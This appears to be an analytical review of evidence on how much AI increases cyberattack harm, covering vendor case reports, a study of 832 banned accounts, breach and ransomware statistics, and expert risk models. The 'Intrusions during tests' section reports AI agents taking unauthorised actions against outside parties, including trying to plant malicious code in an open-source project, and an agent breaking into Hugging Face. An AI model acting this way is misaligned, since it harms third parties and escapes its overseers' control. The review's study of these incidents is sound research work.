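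Google had "high confidence" that a model helped to find the flaw and write the exploit, although it did not think the model was Gemini. It based this conclusion on the code, which had textbook-style explanations and a severity score that a model had apparently made up. These features are good evidence that AI wrote the code but weaker evidence that it found the flaw, because a person could have noticed the mistake and then asked a model to write the exploit. Google also points out that the flaw was a logic error, which ordinary scanning software tends to miss and language models are good at noticing, but people notice such errors too.

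The exploit was much less powerful than the browser attacks that OpenAI and Anthropic describe, because it required a valid username and password. But stolen passwords are common, and the exploit could have left organisations with two-factor authentication almost as exposed to attackers who had them as Change Healthcare, whose portal lacked it.

In the same report, Google says that groups linked to the Chinese and North Korean governments were also using AI to research vulnerabilities. One North Korean group sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and check exploits for them. Google thinks the resulting collection of exploits would have been impractical to manage without AI. This is a change from January 2025, when Google found that government-backed groups were using Gemini mostly for routine work. These findings don't show how many break-ins the new exploits led to.

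AI may have done more harm through flaws that had just become public. In late August 2026, attackers exploited two zero-days in PaperCut, a program that manages office printers. Riley (2026), in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, reports that security researchers used language models to write working exploits within a day of the flaws becoming public. Another campaign began four days after disclosure and hit hundreds of organisations. GreyNoise, a company that monitors attacks across the internet, reportedly believes that those attackers used language models to build their exploits. They gained administrator control in one victim's network within minutes.

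Of all the recorded cases, this one comes closest to showing widespread harm beyond phishing and scanning. The attackers apparently needed a new exploit, AI apparently wrote it, and there were hundreds of victims. But similar attacks might have happened without AI. Someone had already exploited the flaws in August, so a working exploit existed and might have spread. Even before AI, skilled people could sometimes write exploits within days. AI may have brought the attacks forward by a few days, which would matter only to organisations that installed the patch during those days.

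In September, Google described attackers who used AI agents to plan, build and carry out a mass theft of login details in under six hours, according to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*. But Google said at the time that it had not seen attackers use a fully autonomous system against real targets.

In November, Google Threat Intelligence Group announced that attacks by AI agents had crossed "a significant threshold". Its investigators had found a system that monitored patches to widely used web software. The system identified what each patch fixed, wrote an exploit and launched it, with no person involved at any stage of the intrusion (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*). The targets appear to have been mainly French websites in media, entertainment and education. The code contained comments in Russian,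 but Google did not name a group or government.

The system attacked known flaws, so a website that had installed the patch in time was safe from it. But it also wrote its own exploits, which goes beyond scanning. Riley reports that Google thinks attackers may find writing exploits for patched flaws more efficient than hunting for zero-days, because a patch gives the model a limited amount of material to study. If Google is right, attackers could gain a lot from AI even if it never finds a zero-day.

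How much damage the system did is unclear because the published accounts don't give the number of victims or their losses. Investigators found victims' data on the attackers' server, so at least some of the attacks worked. Google also says these automated attacks leave many traces, which for now makes them easier to detect.

Sysdig reported an end-to-end AI attack in July, two months before Google said it had seen no fully autonomous ones. The two companies seem to define autonomy differently. In the attack Sysdig reported, JadePuffer's agent attacked a system after someone had set it to work, while the system Google found kept producing new attacks as patches came out. People set up both, so whether an attack is the "first" without human involvement depends heavily on which human decisions count.

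More exploits do not always mean more successful attacks. After the makers of PHP released emergency patches in October 2026, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Otto reports that most did not work and that AI had probably written them.

### What 832 banned accounts did

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) gives a broader picture of what attackers do with AI than a collection of remarkable cases can. It examines 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The sample is not random, because the researchers picked accounts with enough detail to match the user's actions to techniques in the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue.

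| What the user got AI to help with | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Writing malware | 67% |
| Disguising malicious code or files | 65% |
| Collecting data from a victim's machine | 56% |
| Weakening security software | 55% |
| Lateral movement | 6.5% |

Most users wanted help with preparation, and only 54 of the 832 used AI for lateral movement. This supports the sceptics' view that attackers mostly carry out the later stages themselves, but not the narrower claim that they use AI only for phishing and scanning, since they also used it to write malware.

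Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. They assigned up to 35 points for the attacker's intent, skill and efforts to avoid detection, up to 35 for how much the model could help, and up to 30 for actual or potential damage. Tools that can act by themselves raised the score for the model's help. The share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Phishing became less common, while looking for user accounts inside a victim's network became more common.

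The researchers acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. It could explain all of it only if Anthropic had become about two and a half times better at catching and documenting the riskier accounts, relative to the low-risk ones. That would be a large change, but it is possible because Anthropic developed new detection methods after both campaigns it exposed in 2025. So the rise is decent evidence that attackers were moving towards more dangerous uses, but its exact size means little.

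The 54 accounts that used AI for lateral movement averaged a risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. Guru and colleagues call lateral movement the strongest marker of a high-risk attacker. That finding may be partly circular, because they score lateral movement as one of the riskiest activities.

Guru and colleagues' most surprising result is that an attacker's skill was only weakly related to the rest of their risk score. With skill removed from the score, the correlation between the two was 0.28, so differences in skill accounted for about 8% of the variation in the other parts. The number of techniques an attacker used was an equally weak guide to risk. The Chinese espionage group scored the maximum of 100 with 30 techniques, while some low-risk users had more than 30. According to Guru and colleagues, the group stood out because it had built a system that let Claude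 carry out one stage after another.

If unskilled people can now do nearly as much harm as skilled ones, the number of dangerous attackers could grow quickly. But the weak correlation between skill and harm could have more mundane explanations. Claude graded users' skill from their prompts and use of tools, and any errors in those grades would make the correlation look weaker than it is. For example, Claude could easily mistake an expert who types short, careless requests for a beginner. The most skilled attackers may also have avoided detection or used other models. And the score partly measures potential harm, so a beginner with a high score may not have harmed anyone.

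### Intrusions during tests

Some intrusions in 2026 had no human attacker. During the summer, an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Otto reports that the agent did not appear to have specific targets. California later sued OpenAI over its agents' hacking that summer.

In July, AI agents that AISI was testing took unauthorised actions against people and organisations outside the test. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project, but a maintainer rejected it. AISI has found no resulting harm from any of the actions, though it says some of the attempts came close to succeeding.

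The agents had internet access and no filters against misuse, and in some runs an error in the instructions made the task appear impossible to complete within the rules. The runs were not fully independent, because some agents reused accounts left by earlier ones. The rate of one run in five for Mythos 5 therefore does not show how the model behaves in ordinary use. The incidents still show that counting only deliberate attacks can miss some of the harm AI might cause.

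### What the record leaves out

An AI company can see only what happens on its own platform. Anthropic knows what its users asked Claude to do but not what they did with other models. Google identified the May exploit from the attackers' code and doesn't know which model wrote it. The system that Google exposed in November also ran some models locally, where no AI company could see the requests.

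Companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says it picked the most notable and novel cases for its September report, and that they are not typical. They show what is possible, but not how often such cases occur.

Nearly all the companies that publish these cases sell AI, security products or both. A security firm may win customers by making AI attacks sound frightening, and an AI company can advertise the power of its model and its skill at catching criminals. But an AI company also has a reason to play down its model's role in crimes such as extorting money from healthcare providers. It isn't clear which way the bias runs overall, but the most trustworthy details are probably those that embarrass the company reporting them, such as Anthropic's admission that Claude did most of the work for Chinese spies and invented some of its results.

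Outsiders can rarely check these accounts because the companies seldom name the victims. However, Microsoft had separately reported on one of the Russian-linked group's methods in July 2026, and GreyNoise published its findings on the PaperCut attacks independently of Google.

Failed attacks mostly go unreported, so it is hard to say how often AI-run attacks succeed. The Chinese espionage campaign is unusual because the number of targets is known. If the "handful" of successes was four or five out of 30, the success rate was around 15%. JadePuffer and the ShinyHunters affiliates may have failed against an unknown number of other organisations.

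Attackers who hide well are also missing from the record. Google's investigators found the patch-watching system on a server that its operators had left exposed, and they recognised the May exploit as AI's work partly because the code still contained the explanations and the invented score. A more careful criminal could have deleted these in a few minutes, and investigators might then have recorded the exploit as an ordinary zero-day.

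A count of attacks that involve AI would not measure how much difference AI makes, even if every use of AI were detected. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, told ITPro in September 2026 that "we can assume that all threat actors are using AI in some capacity". If he is right, that count will soon be almost the same as a count of all attacks.

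## Breach, loss and zero-day statistics

If AI let attackers do much more harm, total breaches, losses and exploited flaws should eventually rise, even if investigators could not recognise AI's part in each attack. Some of these totals have risen, but much of the data predates the strongest models, and the totals also change for reasons unrelated to AI.

### How breaches begin

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* is one of the broadest studies of how attackers get into computer systems. Verizon, an American telecommunications company, combined its own investigations with data from almost a hundred contributors, including incident-response firms, law enforcement and insurers. The report covers more than 31,000 security incidents from November 2024 to October 2025. More than 22,000 were breaches, meaning that someone without authorisation definitely obtained data.

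| First step in the breach | Previous edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a vulnerability | 20% | 31% |
| Using stolen or guessed credentials | 22% | 13% |
| Phishing | 16% | 16% |
| Pretexting (deceiving someone in a conversation, often by phone) | Not listed as a first step | 6% |

Exploits overtook credentials for the first time in the study's 19 years. Credential abuse fell partly because some breaches that would once have counted as credential abuse now count as pretexting. Under the old categories, the credential abuse figure would have been 16%. Attackers still used credentials at some point in 39% of breaches, so many who got in another way used them later.

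Changes in Verizon's sample may explain some of the rise in exploits. Verizon added contributors and collected more data in bulk from large extortion and espionage campaigns, in which attackers may use one flaw against hundreds of organisations. If 2,000 of 10,000 breaches in a sample began with an exploit, adding 1,600 from exploit campaigns that earlier editions would have missed would raise the share from 20% to 31%, even with no change in crime. The real effect was probably smaller, because bulk collection also adds breaches that began in other ways. But exploits were already the most common starting point in Mandiant's 2024 investigations, at 33%, so the change may have been less sudden than Verizon's figures suggest.

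Slower patching is another likely cause. CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, keeps a list of vulnerabilities that attackers have exploited. In Verizon's data on more than 13,000 organisations, they fully fixed 26% of these flaws in 2025, down from 38% in 2024, and the median time to do so rose from 32 days to 43. Organisations did no less work, but they had more to fix, as the typical organisation had 16 such flaws, up from 11. In a separate dataset, organisations patched 30% more copies of flaws before CISA listed them than they had the year before, but the share they patched that early fell from 17% to 12%.

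Accounts of the study disagree about AI's role. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* blames slow patching and notes that the data predates the surge in AI-assisted vulnerability research. Infosecurity Magazine's *Verizon DBIR* says Verizon suggested that attackers may already have been using AI to find and exploit more flaws. Verizon's press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), makes the stronger claim that AI is cutting the time attackers need to exploit known flaws from months to hours. A count of how breaches began can't show this, because it doesn't record how long each exploit took to write or whether AI wrote it.

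The study period ended more than five months before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and about ten months before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, so neither model can have caused the sharp rise in exploitation. The figures don't measure what happened once such models existed.

### What Verizon found about AI

To study AI directly, Verizon worked with Anthropic on data about 793 banned users. This was an earlier version of the 832-account dataset that Guru and colleagues examined. Of the techniques these users sought help with for getting into a system, 44% involved phishing and 32% exploiting vulnerabilities.

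Verizon then checked how unusual all the users' techniques were by counting the known malicious programs and hacking tools that used each one. The median technique had 55 known examples, and fewer than 2.5% of the observed techniques had one or none. Verizon concluded that AI's main effect so far was to automate and scale up methods that defenders already knew how to detect.

This is good evidence that attackers mostly used AI for familiar work, but the test could easily miss a new exploit. Verizon's categories come from the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue and describe broad methods. If an attacker used AI to find a zero-day in a company's web server, the attack would fall under exploiting an internet-facing server, which is a very common technique. Verizon acknowledges that "rare" in its analysis doesn't mean entirely new.

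The phishing figures are more informative. Attackers often asked AI for help with phishing, and Verizon had reported a year earlier that AI-assisted text in malicious emails had doubled, yet phishing's share of breaches did not change. Verizon infers that AI may not have made phishing more successful against organisations, which fits Lukošiūtė and Swanda's argument that writing the email was never the bottleneck. However, the share would also stay flat if phishing breaches grew at the same rate as other breaches. The study also leaves out fraud against individuals, where better writing might matter more.

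### Exploited zero-days

Charrier and colleagues report that Google counted 100 zero-days used by attackers in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025. Google's annual totals have ranged from 60 to 100 since 2021. Because they vary this much, nobody could tell from the 2025 total whether AI had added ten or twenty zero-days.

Criminals used few of the zero-days from 2025. Google linked nine to groups that were probably or certainly after money, and only two of those nine to operations that led to ransomware. For the first time, Google attributed more zero-days to companies that sell surveillance tools than to traditional state espionage groups. These companies and state groups could already afford exploits before AI made them cheaper.

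The count also measures flaws, not attacks or victims. Charrier and colleagues say longer exploit chains increased the number of mobile zero-days in 2025, because an attacker needed more flaws to reach the same goal. If attackers carried out the same ten attacks with three zero-days each instead of two, the count would rise from 20 to 30. Conversely, one zero-day in widely used business software can lead to hundreds of victims.

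Google's next study, *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026), came out on September 30. Markovic (2026) reports its main figures in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*, and the monthly averages for all exploited flaws can be calculated from those figures.

| | 2025 | January–August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Exploited flaws | 127 | 141 |
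| Exploited flaws per month | 10.6 | 17.6 |
| Zero-days per month | 8 | 11 |
| Exploited flaws that Google rated high-risk | 28 | 75 |

If zero-days continue at 11 a month, 2026 will end with about 132, a third more than the record set in 2023. The increase is unlikely to be just chance. If zero-days appeared independently at the 2023 rate, eight months would produce 88 or more only about 1% of the time. They don't appear independently, since investigators may discover a whole chain at once, so chance could play a larger part than this calculation suggests. The increase is still the clearest sign in these totals that something changed in 2026.

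Google's averages suggest that zero-days contributed to the rise in exploited flaws, although The Record, a cybersecurity news site, quotes Google as attributing the rise to attackers quickly exploiting high-risk flaws "rather than a flood of new zero-days". Exploited flaws rose by about seven a month and zero-days by about three, so zero-days account for roughly 40% of the increase if the larger count includes all of them.

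The security company VulnCheck has a much longer list of exploited flaws. It added 495 in the first half of 2026, up 10% on the previous six months, according to *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026). The number of newly published flaws rose by 45%. About 200 flaws came under attack within 31 days of publication, almost the same as Garrity's figures for 2024 and 2025.

VulnCheck's nearest measure to a zero-day count is the share of flaws with evidence of exploitation on or before the day of publication. This share fell from 28.9% in 2025 to 23.4% in the first half of 2026. That is about 116 flaws, compared with roughly 130 in the previous six months if the 2025 share applied then. Google's count of zero-days rose, while VulnCheck's nearest equivalent seems to have fallen slightly. Google's count included July and August, which may explain some of the difference. The two organisations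 also define exploitation and publication differently. Google's count alone is therefore not enough to support a claim that AI has increased zero-day attacks.

### Ransomware victims and payments

Ransomware groups claimed more victims in the third quarter of 2026 than in any earlier quarter. *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks* (Coker, 2026) reports that the research company Comparitech counted 2,627 claimed attacks. *The State of Ransomware in Q3 2026* (Connolly, 2026) also reports new highs. *Ransomware reaches record highs in Q3* (Davison, 2026) reports that the security company Check Point found that the ten largest groups accounted for less than half of the activity it observed, a record low. If AI were making it easier to start a ransomware business, more small groups would be one likely result, but large groups breaking up would also produce more small groups.

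Claimed-attack figures come from the criminals themselves. They publish victims' names partly to put pressure on those who have not paid, so the list can grow when fewer victims pay. Suppose criminals attack 100 organisations and name every one that refuses to pay. If the share paying falls from 40% to 28%, the list grows from 60 names to 72, a 20% rise with no change in the number of attacks.

Total ransomware payments have not risen with the number of claimed attacks. *Ransomware Payments and Insurance Have Created a Market That Will Not Stop* (Trent, 2026) cites figures from Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency. Victims paid about $820 million in 2025, 8% less than in 2024, while claimed attacks rose by about 50%, so revenue per claimed attack fell by nearly 40%. About 28% of victims paid, and the share was below 21% in the cases that the security company GuidePoint negotiated in the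 third quarter of 2026. Verizon found a similar trend, with 69% of victims refusing to pay and the median payment falling from $150,000 to $139,875.

Ransom payments can fall without victims suffering less, because a company that refuses to pay may still lose weeks of work, spend millions on recovery and see its customers' data published. The $820 million is less than 0.2% of the roughly $500 billion that Lukosiute and colleagues estimate cybercrime costs each year. Ransom payments are better evidence of attackers' earnings than of harm to victims, and those earnings affect how many more attacks they will try.

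Mass extortion with zero-days has become less attractive. Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) describes how the criminal group CL0P has repeatedly bought a zero-day for a product that many companies use to store or transfer files, copied as much data as possible and demanded money from each victim. In its first such campaign, in 2021, the exploit reportedly cost a few hundred thousand dollars. Coveware, which helps ransomware victims, estimates that about a quarter of the victims paid and that CL0P probably earned tens of millions of dollars.

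An exploit was a small expense for CL0P, even when it had to buy one from people. A free one would have raised the group's profit by at most a few percent. If victims now seldom pay to stop a leak, cheaper exploits won't bring that income back. This supports the view that exploits are not always the bottleneck. A less wealthy group could still benefit from cheaper exploits, because it might not have a few hundred thousand dollars to risk.

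Other extortion groups don't need an exploit. Coveware warned in *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (October 2026) that several groups were studying law firms' websites, then emailing and phoning senior partners to trick them into giving up data. It expected the campaign to affect most of the 100 largest American law firms. AI could help with such calls, but any extra harm would come from social engineering rather than breaking into well-defended software.

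### Scams, breach costs and insurance

The most direct official figure for losses involving AI also covers deception. CTV News reports that, according to the FBI, Americans lost more than $893 million to AI-related scams in 2025. That is slightly more than the ransomware payments Chainalysis found worldwide that year. The figure depends on someone recognising AI's part in the scam, so it misses cases where victims never realise that a voice was cloned, and may include ordinary scams that victims wrongly blame on AI.

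Even an accurate figure would not show how much money AI caused people to lose, since many scammers would have found some victims without it. These losses also don't contradict the experts who doubted AI's value for advanced attacks, because those experts generally accepted that it would help with scams.

CTV News also says that AI "drove" one in four of the data breaches in an IBM report. The article does not define an AI-driven breach, which might mean a break-in that an AI agent carried out, a phishing email that a model polished, or both. The figure is therefore no evidence that AI is causing more technical intrusions.

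The study behind it has other limits. ASIS International's *Average Cost Of A Data Breach Hits Six Million Dollars* says IBM studied 602 organisations that had suffered breaches between March 2025 and February 2026. Because the study includes only breached organisations, it can estimate what a breach costs but can't show whether breaches are becoming more common. It also leaves out the largest breaches, covering none with more than 115,380 records. IBM found that attackers used impersonation in the most damaging breaches, which is again a form of social engineering.

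Insurance claims could provide a better measure. An insurer knows how many organisations it covers, so it can calculate what share of them claim each year, and it has reason to check each loss before paying. Claims would still miss uninsured victims and losses above a policy's limit. Insurers would also need to record how each attacker got in and what AI did. CTV News quotes Jud Dressler, who heads the risk operations centre at the cyber insurer Resilience, as saying that attackers use AI at every stage but that people still run the attacks. His statement doesn't show whether insurers are paying out more because of AI.

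### Other reasons for totals to change

The number of exploited flaws in the statistics depends partly on how people record flaws. Garrity notes that the number rose considerably from 2024, at about the time three security firms began registering many more flaws in WordPress plugins. Registering more flaws can raise the count even if attackers are doing nothing new. Better detection can also raise it. If investigators used AI to find more zero-day attacks in old network records, Google's total would rise even if attackers had used no more zero-days than before.

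More published flaws also give attackers more to choose from. According to Markovic, monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. Researchers using AI found some of these flaws, but nobody knows how many, because public records have no standard label for AI discoveries and cloud companies often fix flaws without registering them. Only 0.23% of the flaws disclosed in those eight months came under attack in that time, so a doubling of disclosures need not mean a doubling of harm. That share may grow, since attackers had only a few weeks to exploit the August flaws.

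Slower patching and faster attackers are particularly hard to tell apart in breach statistics, because both lengthen the time an organisation is exposed. Suppose an exploit appears ten days after an organisation detects a flaw. If patching takes 32 days, as it typically did in Verizon's previous edition, the organisation is exposed for 22 days. If patching slows to 43 days, the exposure rises by half, to 33 days, although the attackers are no faster. If patching still takes 32 days but AI produces the exploit on the day the flaw is detected, the exposure is almost as long, at 32 days.

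The two causes can also be connected. AI may find so many flaws that organisations can't patch them fast enough. If so, an attack on an unpatched machine could be partly due to AI even if the attacker never used it. In February 2026, for example, a serious flaw that an AI research agent had found in remote-access software became public. The Record reports that one group of attackers was exploiting it within four days, and five more groups within a week. Without the announcement, they might never have learned of the flaw, or they might have found it themselves later, when no patch existed.

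AI can help both attackers and defenders a lot without changing the total number of victims. If it doubles the number of exploits attackers produce but halves the share of organisations still vulnerable when each one arrives, the number of victims stays the same. A flat total is therefore weak evidence that AI isn't helping attackers, though it is better evidence that victims are no worse off on balance.

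Breach, loss and zero-day statistics also depend on how many attackers there are and what they choose to do. More people may take up extortion because they have lost their jobs or because the police are less likely to catch them, and a war may lead governments to use zero-days they had been saving. These changes need not involve AI, even when they happen in the same year as a new model release.

### What could isolate AI's effect

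An ideal experiment would give AI to randomly chosen criminals and compare how much harm they and the others did, but it would be unethical. A more practical approach is to compare attacks that AI helps with a lot to attacks it helps with less, before and after models improve.

For instance, a model can study a patch more easily when the program's source code is public. Suppose attackers exploited 100 flaws in open-source programs and 100 in closed ones in the year before a capable model came out, and 160 in open-source programs and 130 in closed ones in the year after. The rise of 30 in closed programs would be a rough estimate of how much exploitation would have grown anyway. Open-source programs rose by 60, so the extra 30 would be an estimate of AI's effect. This estimate would be too low if AI also helped attackers with closed programs, and too high if attackers had switched from closed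 programs to open ones.

Investigators could also compare a group of attackers banned by an AI company with similar groups that kept their access. If the banned group then carried out fewer break-ins than the others, the difference would suggest how much the model had helped. The AI company would need to share the dates of its bans with firms that investigate attacks, and the test would fail if the group quickly switched to another model.

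No published study appears to have isolated AI's effect on real breaches or losses in either of these ways. The closest comparison is Garrity's, which covers 1,061 vulnerabilities that people found with AI. Attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%, compared with an overall rate of 1.4%. Garrity sees no sign that AI-found flaws are inherently more likely to be attacked.

With only 14 exploited flaws, the true rate could plausibly be from 0.7% to 2.2%. The comparison also mixes flaws of different ages, because Garrity's overall rate divides all the flaws that VulnCheck added to its list, including old ones, by the number of newly published flaws. The roughly 200 flaws that attackers exploited within 31 days are only about 0.6% of those published in the half-year. Most of the AI-found flaws were probably recent, so comparing them with other recent flaws might show that attackers exploited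 them more often than usual.

Even then, AI might not be the reason. Google found that half of the flaws that AI had probably discovered let an attacker run code remotely on a victim's machine, compared with 26% of other flaws. It thinks this is largely because researchers point AI at important systems. A fair comparison would have to match flaws by affected software and severity, as well as age. Even that comparison would measure how dangerous researchers' AI discoveries are once they become public, rather than how much more harm attackers do when they use AI.

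## Risk models and expert judgement

No published study has isolated AI's effect on real losses, so researchers have tried to estimate it. Some break an attack into parts, judge how much AI helps with each, and combine those judgements. Others ask experts or forecasters for an overall view.

### Nine kinds of attack

In a project led by the research organisation SaferAI, Murray and colleagues built one of the first systematic models of cyber harm from AI. They chose nine attacks that had been common, or were at least realistic, and that they expected AI to help with.

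| Attacker | Attack | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Amateur with up to $1,000 | Phishing, then altering an invoice to redirect the payment | Small company or regional bank |
| One to three criminals with about $10,000 | Getting in with bought passwords, then threatening to publish data | Small or medium-sized organisation with sensitive data |
| One to three criminals with about $10,000 | Phishing to steal passwords and sell them | Small or medium-sized company |
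| About ten professionals with up to $1 million | Flooding a service with traffic, sometimes for ransom | Bank, retailer or telecom company |
| About ten criminals with about $1 million | Ransomware, starting with a flaw in an internet-facing program | Small or medium-sized company |
| About ten criminals with about $1 million | Ransomware, starting with a flaw in an internet-facing program | Large company |
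| Leading state hackers | Local power cuts, starting with a zero-day | Regional electricity company |
| Leading state hackers | Power cuts for about a million customers, starting with a zero-day | Major electricity company |
| Top state unit on a priority operation | Stealing weapons designs with malware that keeps rewriting itself | Large defence contractor |

Four of the nine attacks begin with an exploit, so the model covers a good deal beyond phishing and scanning. But the scenarios are narrow, and adding them up would not give the total harm from cybercrime.

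### From test scores to estimates

Murray and colleagues first estimated how each attack goes without AI, using data from governments, police and security companies. They then estimated how AI would change those figures, using two sets of test tasks. Cybench contains capture-the-flag tasks, and BountyBench contains real flaws from programmes that pay people to report them.

They then asked experts to imagine that the attackers had a model able to solve every task up to a certain difficulty, and to estimate how likely the attackers would be to complete each step, how many attackers there would be, how often they would try, and how much damage they would do.

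Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts approached agreed to take part. They considered only the ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized company. For each question they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two values. They discussed their reasons online and then revised their estimates.

Each expert had to make 50 estimates for this scenario alone. For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues instead asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different kinds of security specialist. A human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

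Because the answers are ranges, a computer picks a random value from each of one expert's ranges and multiplies the values together. Repeating this many thousands of times with different experts produces a spread of possible yearly losses. Murray and colleagues did this for the best AI of late 2025 and for a "saturated" level, at which a model solves even the hardest tasks they selected. They assumed that attackers had full use of the model's abilities and that defenders did nothing new.

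### Ransomware against a small company

In the ransomware scenario, for example, Murray and colleagues estimated the number of criminal groups by starting with about 700 ransomware affiliates, criminals who carry out attacks with ransomware supplied by a larger gang. They assumed that 200 of these were groups of about ten people. They then assumed that 40% of these groups attacked companies of this size, that 40% of those both stole and encrypted data, and that 29% of the groups that did both got in through a software flaw. That leaves about nine groups, which they rounded to ten.

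They had three estimates of how many attacks each group attempts in a year: 150 based on how long an attack takes, 350 based on past successes, and 400 based on the income a group needs. They settled on 200, giving the most weight to the first estimate.

An attack has nine steps that can fail, including getting in (60% likely to succeed), running malicious code (50%) and moving through the network (65%). Multiplying all nine probabilities gives a 6.4% chance that the attack succeeds. Recovering from a successful attack costs the victim about $650,000. Ransoms average $550,000, but only 30% of victims pay, so ransoms add an average of $165,000 per attack.

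| | Without AI | Best AI of late 2025 | Saturated level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Chance of success | 6.4% | 11.0% | 14.1% |
| Damage per success | $815,000 | $915,000 | $947,000 |
| Yearly harm | $104 million | $258 million | $590 million |

Murray and colleagues round the damage to $0.8 million and get $102 million a year without AI. The figures with AI come from multiplying the simulated experts' most likely values in the same way. These figures help show where the increase comes from, but a product of most likely values is not the most likely total.

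With the AI of late 2025, harm rises to about two and a half times its original level, mainly because attacks succeed more often. No single step has to become much easier, because an average improvement of about 6% per step over nine steps multiplies the chance of success by 1.7.

In the full simulation, the 90% range for the annual total with the AI of late 2025 runs from about $9 million to $1.7 billion. The top of that range is about 200 times the bottom, so the uncertainty is far larger than the estimated effect of AI.

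The human experts expected AI to increase harm much more than the simulated experts did, in some cases more than ten times as much. The two groups gave similar probabilities for the steps of an attack, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower.

The human experts also disagreed with each other about what holds attackers back. Some thought the hardest part of entering the ransomware business was being accepted by a gang, since LockBit, a well-known gang, had demanded a deposit of one bitcoin. Others thought newcomers could use old ransomware code without joining a gang, although victims might not take an unknown group's threats seriously. They also disagreed about ransom payments, because a model that is good at hacking may be no better at negotiating.

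### Results across the scenarios

Estimated harm rose in seven of the nine scenarios with the AI of late 2025, and it rose most in the phishing scenario. Neither skilled nor unskilled attackers consistently benefited more from AI. The number of attempts per attacker was never the main reason for a change in estimated harm, which is some evidence against the idea that AI merely lets the same people make more attempts. The evidence is weak because it comes mostly from simulated experts.

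The two ransomware scenarios were meant to show whether AI would let criminals move on to larger, better-defended companies. The estimated number of groups attacking small companies grew, while the estimate for large companies barely changed.

Estimated harm fell in two scenarios, ransomware against large companies and espionage. Part of the explanation was that the simulated experts thought AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. The rest seems to be a side effect of how they stated their uncertainty. Murray and colleagues calculate the average of many of their ranges as:

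**average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6**

Suppose the original estimate is 10 attackers, with a range of 1 to 40 and an average of 13.5. If a simulated expert keeps the most likely value at 10 but narrows the range to 5–15, the average drops to 10 and estimated harm falls by about a quarter. The two declines are therefore poor evidence that AI makes any attacker less dangerous.

### The National Academies consultation

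The National Academies took a different approach in an expert consultation published in June 2026, which gives the considered view of three people rather than a survey of the field. The three are Nadya Bliss of Arizona State University, Paul England, formerly of Microsoft Research, and Giovanni Vigna of the University of California, Santa Barbara. They took advice from five named outsiders, including Dawn Song of Berkeley and the head of Texas Cyber Command, and from a discussion at the Academies' Forum on Cyber Resilience. Five more experts reviewed a draft, but the National Academies did not ask them to endorse it.

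The three concluded that AI will probably favour attackers in the near term. AI can reduce the steps and time needed to find flaws, write exploits and deceive people. Defenders' work is harder to speed up because they have to check alerts, coordinate teams and install patches without breaking anything. In the longer term, they thought AI could give defenders the advantage. They expected limits on access to the best models to give defenders some time, but not to last as the technology spreads.

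They emphasised different parts of this outlook. *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks* (Galvin, 2026) quotes England as "cautiously optimistic" about the longer term and most concerned with shortening the dangerous period before it. Vigna stressed that defenders could gain the advantage with investment and collaboration. Bliss was more concerned about incentives, and argued that without the right ones, security will keep getting less attention than new capabilities. Bliss also said in *AI is a cybersecurity problem — and also a solution* (ASU News, 2026) that launching a sophisticated attack used to take a fairly sophisticated attacker.

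The consultation supports the view that AI helps with hard tasks as well as easy ones. But it gives no probabilities or dollar figures, so it can't show how much harm to expect. Attackers could also gain an advantage without total losses rising much, for example if they used that advantage mainly for spying.

### Surveys and forecasts

Few of the numbers from surveys and forecasting questions measure losses from AI-enabled attacks. The World Economic Forum (2026) found that 73% of its respondents said cyber-enabled fraud had personally affected them or someone in their network during 2025. The question covered fraud whether or not it involved AI. Including people's networks also makes the figure much higher than the share of people who were victims. If fraud affected 5% of people at random and each respondent knew 25 others, about 74% of respondents would answer yes.

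MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a late 2025 study in which 272 AI experts put the category of weapons and cyberattacks among the five AI risks likely to do the most severe harm within five years. The category also includes chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, so the ranking doesn't show how worried the experts were about cyberattacks alone.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) is more recent. It surveyed experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) between May 19 and June 10, 2026, after Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview. Both groups thought a major AI-driven harm event was more likely than not by 2050. This forecast covers AI-driven harm in general, so it is not an estimate of cyber losses either.

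Forecasting sites have asked narrower questions. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025) concerned critical infrastructure in the G20 countries, with a deadline of July 1, 2026, and drew 327 forecasts from 67 people. Only attacks attributed to a state counted, so the answer would not change even if the cost of every ransomware attack by ordinary criminals doubled.

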